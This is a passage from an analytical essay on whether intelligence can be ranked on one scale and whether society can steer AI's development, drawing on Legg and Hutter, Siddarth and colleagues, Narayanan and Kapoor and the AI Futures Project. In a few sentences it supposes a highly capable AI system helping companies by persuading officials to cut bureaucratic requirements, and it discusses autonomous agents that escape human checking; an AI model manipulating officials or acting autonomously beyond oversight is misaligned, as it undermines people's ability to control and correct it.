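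Realists can reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different methods. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a human description imposed on the ant. The realists' position seems stronger, at least for practical purposes, because we can put an ant and a hiker in the same desert and measure how far from home each ends up without first deciding whether they face the same problem in some deeper sense. But that measures only navigation in a desert. To measure intelligence, a realist has to combine results from deserts, forests and everywhere else, and decide how much weight to give each.

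### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score is an attempt to measure intelligence on a single scale. It is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across environments, in which an environment's weight halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that simulates it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, and that agent A is good at the maze and agent B is good at the card game.

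| | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score if maze takes 3 bits and card game 5 | Score if maze takes 5 bits and card game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.050 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.125 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or 0.106, and is the more intelligent agent. With the second, B scores much higher, although both agents behave as before. A scores higher than B only if the maze's weight is more than 1.75 times the card game's.

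The number of bits can change because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for dealing cards makes card games shorter to describe. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and this number is small for reasonable languages. Even so, two extra bits cut an environment's weight to a quarter, and ten cut it to about a thousandth.

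Hutter himself later helped to show how serious this is. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice of language can bring AIXI, the theoretical agent supposed to score highest, arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and can bring any agent that a computer could run arbitrarily close to the highest. One of their constructions gives a huge weight to an environment that permanently stops all rewards once an agent departs from a chosen pattern of behaviour. The agent then does best by following the pattern, however silly, unless the pattern earns almost nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

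Such languages are contrived, and a realist may reasonably want to exclude them, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula that also fits the first four numbers gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, though nearly all environments take more.

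Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because the basic program can learn a little almost anywhere and Deep Blue can only play chess. But Legg and Hutter don't know where people rank. They suggest that much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, so a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Even someone who accepts their scale therefore can't yet mark the human level on it.

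### Ahead on any weighting

Realists have a good reply to the weights problem. An agent C that earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.95 in the card game would beat both A and B whatever the weights are, so anyone who thinks both environments matter at all should agree that C is the best of the three.

How often this reply helps depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose we compare two systems on ten abilities, and each ability is equally likely to favour either system. If the abilities are independent, one system will lead on all ten only about 0.2% of the time. If they are positively correlated, this will happen much more often. Whether abilities are correlated in AI models and in people is a statistical question that philosophical argument can't settle.

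Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent outperforms another in every environment a computer could simulate, because for any blunder there is some environment that rewards it. The reply therefore works only for a system that is better at everything that matters, and somebody has to decide what matters. That choice reflects human purposes, as a pluralist will say, but the people deciding what to do about AI have human purposes, and a scale based on them may be what they need.

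The newsletter AGI Friday makes a similar point in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* by quoting *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satirical paper claiming to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. The paper argues that "human-level largeness" could mean the same height, volume or weight, and that people vary on all of these. Largeness is indeed ill-defined, but a cruise ship is still larger than any person, which shows that a concept can have obvious cases without an agreed measure.

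The comparison with size is less helpful in less obvious cases. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus but weighs less, and "larger" doesn't specify which measure to use. Geometry also links height, volume and weight, since an object that doubles in every direction has eight times the volume, whereas no rule that simple links skill at chess to skill at comforting a friend.

AGI Friday proposes calling an AI generally intelligent once we can no longer find ways in which it is less capable than people. It acknowledges that adult humans might not count as smarter than chimpanzees by this strict test, since chimpanzees may beat us at a few specific things. But those things don't help chimpanzees much, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison to argue that AI could outclass people.

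The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the argument, still disagrees with part of it. He expects even very skilled AI systems to do some things that look very dumb and are bad for the systems themselves. They may learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, much as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. But this would be hard for a system attempting something very ambitious, because it would face many kinds of problems. Easwaran doesn't think this removes the existential risk, but he thinks a catastrophe would look weirder than the usual story of a machine that smoothly solves every problem it meets.

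### Whether people are general

The human-level claim usually treats people as the model of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, say that human generality is an illusion. In their view, evolution made us good at what we needed for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and we seem general to ourselves because we can't see what we are missing. They argue that humans are bad at chess, even Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest player ever. He is superb compared with other people, but it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

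Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nobody claims that people do well in every possible environment. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny, since there are about $10^{308}$ ways to assign a yes or a no to every combination of just ten yes-or-no inputs.

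This is a weaker objection than it seems. Nearly all of those assignments are patternless lists that no one would ever want to learn, so being unable to learn them is hardly a weakness. Chess is a better example, because people care about it and machines play it far better than we do. It shows that human performance isn't a natural ceiling. It also suggests that "general" may be a poor name for the standard of matching people at what people do, but not that the standard is useless.

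Goldfeder and colleagues aren't full pluralists either. They want researchers to aim for systems that adapt quickly to important tasks, partly because speed of adaptation is a clear metric. If one system learns nearly everything important faster than another, it ranks higher on that metric. The ranking would still depend on which tasks are important, so the problem of choosing weights remains.

### Two readings of the same curves

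Larger models trained on more data have tended to get better at many tasks at once, and their average error falls along a smooth curve. Oldenburg and colleagues describe two interpretations of this. Realists think improvement across so many subjects suggests that the models are converging on a universal process. Oldenburg and colleagues cite *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues judged that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. Pluralists think that a huge body of text contains statistical patterns useful for many kinds of test, and that developers have become good at doing well on the tests they chose. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned in 2021 against treating each success as a first step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that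 the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The two sides also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Pluralists suspect that the jumps come from tests with an arbitrary pass mark. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 60%, so a modest improvement on each step looks like a sudden jump in the score. This is a fair criticism of claims about sudden leaps, but it doesn't favour pluralism. If the underlying improvement is smooth, that supports the belief in a steady trend.

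Oldenburg and colleagues think that more data won't resolve such disagreements, because the two sides start from different ideas of what intelligence is. That seems too pessimistic, because those ideas lead to different expectations that researchers can test. A realist should expect a model that improves at most things to improve at a new task that its developers never had in mind, while a pluralist has much less reason to expect this.

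Mitchell thinks AI does badly on checks of this kind. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she argues that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this isn't true of language models. In one of her examples, a word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this one made every model they tested do substantially worse. A child who could solve the problem without the extra detail would probably not be misled by it for long.

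Apple's results date from 2025 and may not describe the models of late 2026, though Mitchell says that puzzling failures have persisted as the systems have improved. Her more lasting point is that an IQ test or a bar exam can predict how a person will do in other situations because we can assume that the person hasn't memorised much of the internet. We can't assume that about an AI model, so the same score may predict very little. This is a strong objection to putting people and AI models on one scale, but a weaker objection to a scale for AI models alone, because if irrelevant details worsen every model's performance, their ranking could stay the same.

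Mitchell also describes the view of some scholars that language models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, libraries and markets, which give people access to what others have learned. On this view, it makes no sense to compare language models with people, just as it makes no sense to ask when libraries will reach human level, even though a library contains far more knowledge than any reader.

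### Intelligence as a society

Evans and colleagues take this social idea furthest. They write in *Science* that intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational" and that human intelligence is already a property of groups. They think each past leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do what none of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, and the accounting system was, in effect, more intelligent than he was.

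Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the series, with billions of people working alongside far more AI agents, and intelligence "growing like a city". Their account of history is attractive but selective. Chimpanzees also live in groups but have no bureaucracies, so something about individual human brains must have mattered too. The account also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Evans and colleagues say one has already begun, but they reject the idea that it will consist of a single mind improving itself. That objection doesn't apply to Amodei's country of geniuses in a datacenter, which isn't a single mind.

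For evidence from AI itself, they rely on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which two of them co-wrote. The researchers collected written reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from several ordinary chat models, including a close relative of each. Another AI model read the reasoning and counted signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, and clashes between viewpoints. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its chat-model relative to ask and answer questions more than once, and 21 points more likely to change viewpoint more than once, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the reasoning.

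To find out whether this helps, the researchers interfered with a smaller model while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. When they strengthened a feature of the model's internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise like "Oh!", the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

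They also trained a model with only three billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting but not conversational style. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its reasoning came to include more questions and more disagreement. In a final experiment, they first trained some copies of the model to imitate conversations between several characters, and others to imitate a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the first group got 38% of puzzles right and the second 28%.

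Perhaps the most interesting result is that conversational habits grew without any direct reward. But the experiments that tested cause and effect used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles, with one further test on spotting false political headlines. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the advantage of conversational training lasts. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, whereas Kim and colleagues estimate that social behaviour explains "more than 20%" of accuracy, so other factors could explain most of it.

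It isn't clear that the model contains a society, either. The AI judge counted remarks like "Wait, that can't be right" as clashes between perspectives, but a mathematician working alone often says such things. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that simulates a group. A sceptic could read the same findings as showing that models do better when they check their work.

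Even if every reasoning model were a crowd of different voices, intelligence could still have a single scale, just as a decathlon score can rank athletes with different strengths. Kim and colleagues' study is almost entirely about how an intelligence is organised inside, which is a separate question from whether we can rank it from outside. They measured the effect of conversation by the percentage of puzzles solved, which is a single scale for that task. Evans and colleagues even cite a 2010 study, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, whose title suggests that groups, too, might differ along one main dimension.

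### Different risks, and an emptier word

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists mainly fear a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals in every domain, while pluralists see many separate dangers, including biased software in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation. Realists look for alignment methods that would work for any system, and tend to favour rules based on general capability, such as licences for the most capable models. Pluralists prefer rules for each use of AI. The European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems largely by how people use them, is closer to the pluralists' approach.

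This may accurately describe two groups of researchers, but their worries don't follow from their theories of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares fear superintelligence without treating intelligence as a single quantity. A realist might believe that AI will get stuck low on the universal scale and that biased software is the more urgent problem. People also don't have to be pluralists to like the safeguards that Evans and colleagues propose, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring algorithm.

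Pluralism has a more awkward problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues concede. If intelligence is whatever way of thinking succeeds in its own surroundings, almost every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They also ask how we could tell whether a machine was becoming dangerous if none of our measures applied to it. They suggest talking about other properties instead, such as how efficient a system is, how inventive it is compared with others, and how much danger it poses to them.

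A pluralist who accepts this suggestion gives up less than it seems, because all these properties depend on who is involved and where. A system might be very dangerous to a bank and harmless to a farmer. But once we specify who is at risk and in what circumstances, one system can be more dangerous than another, and it can become more dangerous every year. Pluralists can therefore draw rising lines if they label the axis with something more specific than intelligence.

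## The view that AI's direction depends on what is optimised

Even if one scale could rank every AI system, and AI rose steadily along it, people might still be able to steer AI's development. According to the self-driven-path claim, they cannot. Critics of that claim reply that AI becomes whatever people optimise it for, but they use "optimise" in two senses. The word can refer to the objective that a training procedure pushes a model towards, or to the goals and measures of success that companies, funders and governments pursue.

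### Two theses about optimisation

The technical thesis is that a model becomes good mainly at what its developers train it to do. The institutional thesis is that societies choose, through their companies, funders, laws and customers, which AI systems get built and how people use them. Critics often assert both at once, which makes the institutional thesis seem to depend on the technical one.

Society could still shape how AI is developed and used even if the technical thesis were false and any large enough model became good at everything, whatever its developers trained it on. Developers could no longer build a model that was excellent at tutoring but bad at hacking. But a government could still limit the size of models, a hospital could still decide whether AI should help its nurses or replace them, and a court could still decide who pays when AI makes a mistake. Similarly, France gets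 about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, although the physics is the same in both countries.

The technical thesis could also be true while the institutional one is false. Each model might be good only at what its developers trained it for, but competition might force all developers to train for the same things.

| | Societies can choose what gets built | Societies can't choose |
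|---|---|---|
| Models become good mainly at what they are trained for | Developers can deliberately make AI strong in some areas and weak in others | Everyone trains AI for whatever pays or wins wars |
| Training makes models good at nearly everything | People can choose how much AI to build, who controls it and how to use it, but not its mix of abilities | AI becomes generally capable whatever anyone wants |

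The claim that the path is self-driven is true only in the right-hand column. Training experiments can help show which row we are in, but not which column.

### Competition with people, autonomy and central control

In December 2021, Siddarth and colleagues, three of whom held posts at Microsoft, made one of the most sweeping cases for the institutional thesis. They objected to a vision that they found in the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, and called it "actually existing AI". The vision combines autonomy, centralisation and competition with people. They did not object to neural networks or reinforcement learning as such.

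Competition here means that developers judge an AI system by whether it matches or beats a person. Many of the most useful technologies, such as video calls, don't imitate any human ability. Matching a person can also be a misleading target. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, so the machine can pass because it has improved or because the judge and the person have become duller. Developers who aim to automate the work that is valuable today also take today's economy for granted, although skills such as programming would have meant nothing to most earlier generations.

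They compare automation with the "uncanny valley", the observation that people like robots more as they become more lifelike, until the robots are almost human and suddenly seem creepy. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document. A machine that translates badly doesn't threaten the translator's job. A machine that does equally good work for $95 takes the job and saves the customer only $5, while one that does it for $1 takes the job and saves the customer $99. On this view, technology that has only just reached human level does the most harm for the least benefit, at least where workers can't easily find equally good jobs. If the price of AI keeps falling fast, however, this stage will be short, because the $95 translation will soon cost $1, though the translator will still need another job.

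They think the pursuit of autonomy rests on a misunderstanding, because intelligence is social. Autonomy also makes AI more vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. When a system works alone, people don't get the chance to notice that it is pursuing the wrong thing, as they would if it checked with them often. They say AI safety researchers increasingly recognise this, and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that stay uncertain about their goals and keep consulting people.

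Siddarth and colleagues present centralisation as a consequence of the other two aims. If developers want to show that a machine is intelligent by itself, their achievement looks purer when more of the resources go into the machine and fewer people take part. Their example is the language model GPT-3, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in a year through OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. They say that this investment, nearly $7 million per employee, is roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency, and they translate DeepMind's aim of solving intelligence as “Solve central planning”.

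The part of the argument about concentrated power is weaker. Larger models need more computing power, so only a few companies can afford to build the best ones. That would be true even if they all wanted to build assistants that never acted alone. Social networks became highly centralised without competing with human abilities. Conversely, a company could build a highly autonomous model and let anyone download it. Different aims might spread power more widely, but cheaper computing or stricter competition law might do more.

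### Displaced and newly created work

The 2021 paper's main evidence that societies can steer technology comes from the history of work. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that machines would soon leave most people wondering how to fill their leisure. Instead, for about the next forty years, workers in rich countries received a high and steady share of national income, around 70%.

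The paper draws on research by Daron Acemoglu, one of its writers, and Pascual Restrepo. They distinguish displacement, in which machines take over tasks people used to do, from reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In the United States, the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and the new tasks tended to favour people with little education. Over the next thirty years, displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed down, and the new tasks favoured the highly educated. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50–70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation.

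Siddarth and colleagues conclude that the direction of technology matters and that policy can influence it. The period of balance also had strong unions and a commitment to full employment. But they acknowledge that the later decline had other causes, including weaker competition between companies and restrictive housing rules, and that the automation behind it didn't use the tools people now call AI.

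The history also shows less about choice than they suggest. Technology has been better for workers in some periods than in others, but that doesn't show that anyone could have continued the good period by choosing different technology. Engineers in the 1950s may have had many easy ways to create new work, and their successors may have run out of them. Supporting the institutional thesis requires cases in which people deliberately chose one direction when another was also available.

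### Building for something else

Some early computing research aimed to extend people's abilities. In the 1960s the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted a "symbiosis" of people and computers, ran a research office at the American defence department and funded the network that became the internet. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, worried by the enthusiasm for AI, started a rival project to augment human intellect. Six years later his team gave a demonstration that included windows and a mouse. Siddarth and colleagues trace the personal computer back to this work.

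They call their alternative "digital plurality". Its three principles are that technology should complement people, that it should let them take part in setting goals, and that different approaches should build on one another. Their examples include Wikipedia, the bird-watching project eBird and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation, in which more than half of the country's 24 million people had taken part. They also want companies to pay people for the data that trains AI, and to report how their products affect the distribution of wealth and power. They value work on AI ethics and safety, but compare making the present system fairer to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France.

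These cases show that funders with unusual aims can change what gets built, but not that one path replaces another. AI research continued alongside personal computing, and developers later trained language models on Wikipedia and other web pages, so a successful alternative to AI became one of its main sources of training data.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Siddarth and colleagues include in their survey, the engineer Eric Drexler accepted that AI could become extremely capable but denied that it had to take the form of a single agent with goals of its own. People could use a large collection of AI services, each of which would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, and AI could speed up AI research without any one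 system rewriting itself. This would separate capability from autonomy, which the usual picture of rising machine intelligence conflates.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that the choice between imitating workers and augmenting them affects who holds power. Workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machine. If they instead use the machine to do something new, they are still needed and can insist on a share of what it produces. He calls the first outcome a trap because people who have lost their power can't easily change the arrangement that took it away.

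Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is an unambitious goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job, such as herding and making pottery, productivity would have soared and people would have had plenty of leisure. But they would still have had no vaccines, because automating existing jobs wouldn't have created any new products. The example works less well against AI that can do research, since an automated scientist might invent vaccines.

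Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose policies based on this idea in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They want AI that makes workers' expertise more valuable, for example by helping nurses and electricians handle harder problems. They recommend taxing labour and machines more equally and limiting surveillance at work. They also want the government to fund research on tools that complement workers, because they don't expect private companies to do enough of it.

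### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important choices come later. In their account, researchers invent AI methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if its capabilities improve quickly.

They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as “the ability to modify one's environment”. People have gained power mainly through tools and institutions, and AI is another tool, so better AI can make people more capable too. On this view, one should ask what people can do with AI and who lets an AI system act, as well as whether AI alone beats a person alone. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction.

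Their evidence for slow adoption comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn from crashes would have been too dangerous.

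Siddarth and colleagues want developers to build different things, but another version of the institutional thesis hardly constrains the laboratories. In a later guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say people needn't worry so much about the speed of development, because benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed. The claim that AI follows a self-driven path could therefore be true of its capabilities and false of its effects.

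They have since given more attention to the possibility that AI will improve itself. In 2025 they said this wouldn't produce superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world. They pointed to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the problems this causes are well known. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. This qualification matters because the forecasters who disagree with him most expect such a discontinuity. He still denied that anything a company achieved in the laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

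In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new institute to study these bottlenecks and measure progress towards self-improvement, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They accuse many AI executives of technological determinism for assuming that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and say that some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. But they are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials would delay an AI-designed drug, for example, they ask whether the trials could be made faster.

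*AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces the shared determinism to 1990s science fiction, in which Vernor Vinge imagined that superhuman machines would either eliminate people or serve them as if they were gods. The hopes and fears may have come from fiction, but they could still turn out to be right.

### Whether competition leaves a choice

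The strongest objection to the institutional thesis is that competition determines what developers build. A company whose AI asks for approval at every step will lose customers to one whose AI finishes the job without asking. A country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. If so, developers with very different ideals will build much the same systems.

OpenAI's work on Copilot, an example in the 2021 paper, illustrates the problem. Siddarth and colleagues praised it as a step away from autonomy because Copilot was designed to complement human programmers by suggesting code. But customers wanted tools that needed people less, and coding assistants have since become agents that can finish long tasks alone.

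They answer people who blame capitalism by arguing that companies don't simply maximise profit. Social networks optimised for clicks and time spent, which are easy to measure but correlate poorly with whether customers are satisfied or will come back. Turning a complicated problem into a number to maximise therefore did some harm of its own. They note that the cryptocurrency business, which is at least as capitalist, caused different harms, such as hacking and speculative attacks. This is a good reply to the claim that profit determines every detail, but a weaker one to the claim that it determines the general direction, since companies chose clicks expecting them to make money.

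A stronger reply is that governments help determine what is profitable. Suppose that, before tax, a job costs $100 if a person does it and $110 if a machine does. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of machines, the person costs $125 and the machine $115.50. A company facing competition will then automate the job, even though the machine uses more resources. If both were taxed at the same rate, the same competition would lead the company to keep the person.

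Tax rates can't solve the problem between countries, because no government sets the rules for all of them. Siddarth and colleagues call the contest between China and the West false, since both sides would end up with central control by a technical elite. But if two very different political systems are heading for the same result, there is reason to doubt that either is choosing freely. Treaties can limit such races, as they have for some weapons, but only if each side can check what the other is doing. The institutional thesis is therefore much easier to defend when applied to how a country uses AI at work than to whether the world builds more powerful AI.

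### General models and bounded services

AI development since 2019 also seems to count against Drexler's view. Companies once built a separate system for each task, but now one language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program.

But Drexler's proposal was more about autonomy than breadth. One general model can provide thousands of separate services if each copy does a limited job with access only to what it needs, then stops. Many companies use language models in this way. Specialised systems also remain important where general ones have no advantage. Siddarth and colleagues single out DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as the kind of AI they want, because medical researchers need these predictions and people were always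 bad at making them. The rise of agents that work alone for hours is a more serious problem for Drexler than the rise of general models, because it suggests that customers will pay for autonomy even when bounded services are available.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that AI could eventually do everything people can. To automate a task, a company need only pay enough people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next round of training. This argument relies on the technical thesis. If training on a task makes a model good at it, and every task is profitable to automate, developers will eventually train for them all. AI would then become general because developers optimised it for one task after another.

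That is plausible for jobs that many people do in similar ways, but expensive for rare ones, and recordings can't teach a task that nobody has yet done. Workers would also have to agree to make the recordings, and those who understand the purpose might refuse or demand a share of the proceeds, which is roughly what Siddarth and colleagues propose.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, whose writers include some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest users determine how fast it is adopted. Because AI is so general, and somewhat like a human assistant, people can fit it into their work without waiting for their institutions. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it adopts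 a sepsis detector, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. In one survey, 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that time isn't a good measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is true, but the number of users isn't a good measure either, because a doctor who uses AI to check one prescription a week counts the same as one who rebuilds the whole practice around it.

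A more important objection is that the speed of adoption in the wider economy may not matter. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use AI. If they used it to build a vastly more capable system, that system could help them overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucratic requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence turns into power so easily, and this is probably the main point of disagreement. People will regard the bottlenecks as temporary if they think a clever enough system could persuade any institution, but will expect them to last if they think institutions resist even very clever people.

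Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. They rely instead on resilience, which means making society better able to resist and recover from attacks. This requires governments to act in advance, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

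The two sides also disagree about the limits of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit should lie at the human level, given how often better methods had raised it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that the limit isn't fixed, because better polling and training can raise it for people too. They think forecasting depends much less on heavy computation than chess does, so experts with simple software can forecast nearly as well as the available data allow. Contests between AI systems and teams of forecasters can test this.

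The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI resembles earlier technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. This doesn't follow, since something unprecedented could also begin gradually. The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that AI follows a path of its own, whatever people do. An unprecedented technology can still depend on what people choose, and the AI Futures Project's own scenario has alternative endings.

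### The economic claims five years later

In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues wrote that the focus on replacing people was already slowing productivity growth and concentrating wealth. They said that growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, had fallen from 2.8% to 1.3% in all but one member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They expected these harms to get worse if AI developers kept the same aims, and developers largely have.

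Later American figures don't fit the claim about productivity very well. Output per hour grew by more than 2% in 2024, so growth hasn't simply kept slowing.

The claim about distribution looks better supported. Workers' share of American income remains well below its post-war level, but most of the fall came before 2021, so the decline supports the paper's account of the past more than its warning about the future.

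Productivity can rise while labour's share of output falls. If output per hour rises by 2% and real pay per hour by 1%, workers are better off, but a labour share of 50% falls to 50 × 1.01/1.02, or 49.5%. A falling share therefore doesn't mean that wages are falling or that people are losing their jobs. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

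Labour's share of income can fall without AI replacing any workers. Suppose companies that make AI chips pay 20% of their income to workers and all other companies pay 60%. If the chip makers grow from 10% of the economy to 15%, labour's share of total income falls from 56% to 54%, even though each company still pays workers the same share of its income. A boom in building data centres could have this effect before AI automated any jobs. Weaker competition, weaker unions and changes in interest rates or taxes could also reduce labour's share, which was falling long before language models existed.

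The productivity figure is just as ambiguous. AI may have raised it, or companies may have invested more in ordinary equipment, or busier factories may have got more out of the same staff. Even if economists could work out how much AI had changed productivity and labour's share, national statistics would not show what would have happened if companies had built different AI, which is what the institutional thesis is about. Researchers could learn more by tracking pay and output in similar workplaces, some where managers introduced AI to assist staff and others where they introduced it to replace them. That would show whether the choice matters to a company, but not whether a whole country could make the same choice while its competitors did the opposite.

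## Whether one score can rank AI models and people

The claim that one scale ranks both AI models and people is easier to test than the claim that AI progress follows a self-driven path, because benchmark scores provide direct evidence about it. If a single quantity ranks AI models, a model that beats another on one benchmark should usually beat it on the rest. If the same quantity also ranks people, they should fit into the same order. The evidence for a common scale is fairly good for AI models but poor when people are included.

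### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often look for a common scale using principal component analysis. They start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for most of the variation in the table. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

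Whether a given share is impressive depends on the number of benchmarks. Suppose there are $K$ benchmarks whose scores vary equally, and every pair has the same correlation $r$, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The first component then accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

| Correlation between benchmarks | Share with 2 benchmarks | With 5 | With 20 |
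|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 76% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% |

If the first principal component accounted for 50% of the variance in scores on two benchmarks, that would not show the scores were related, because unrelated scores would give the same result. With twenty benchmarks, the same share would require correlations of nearly 0.5.

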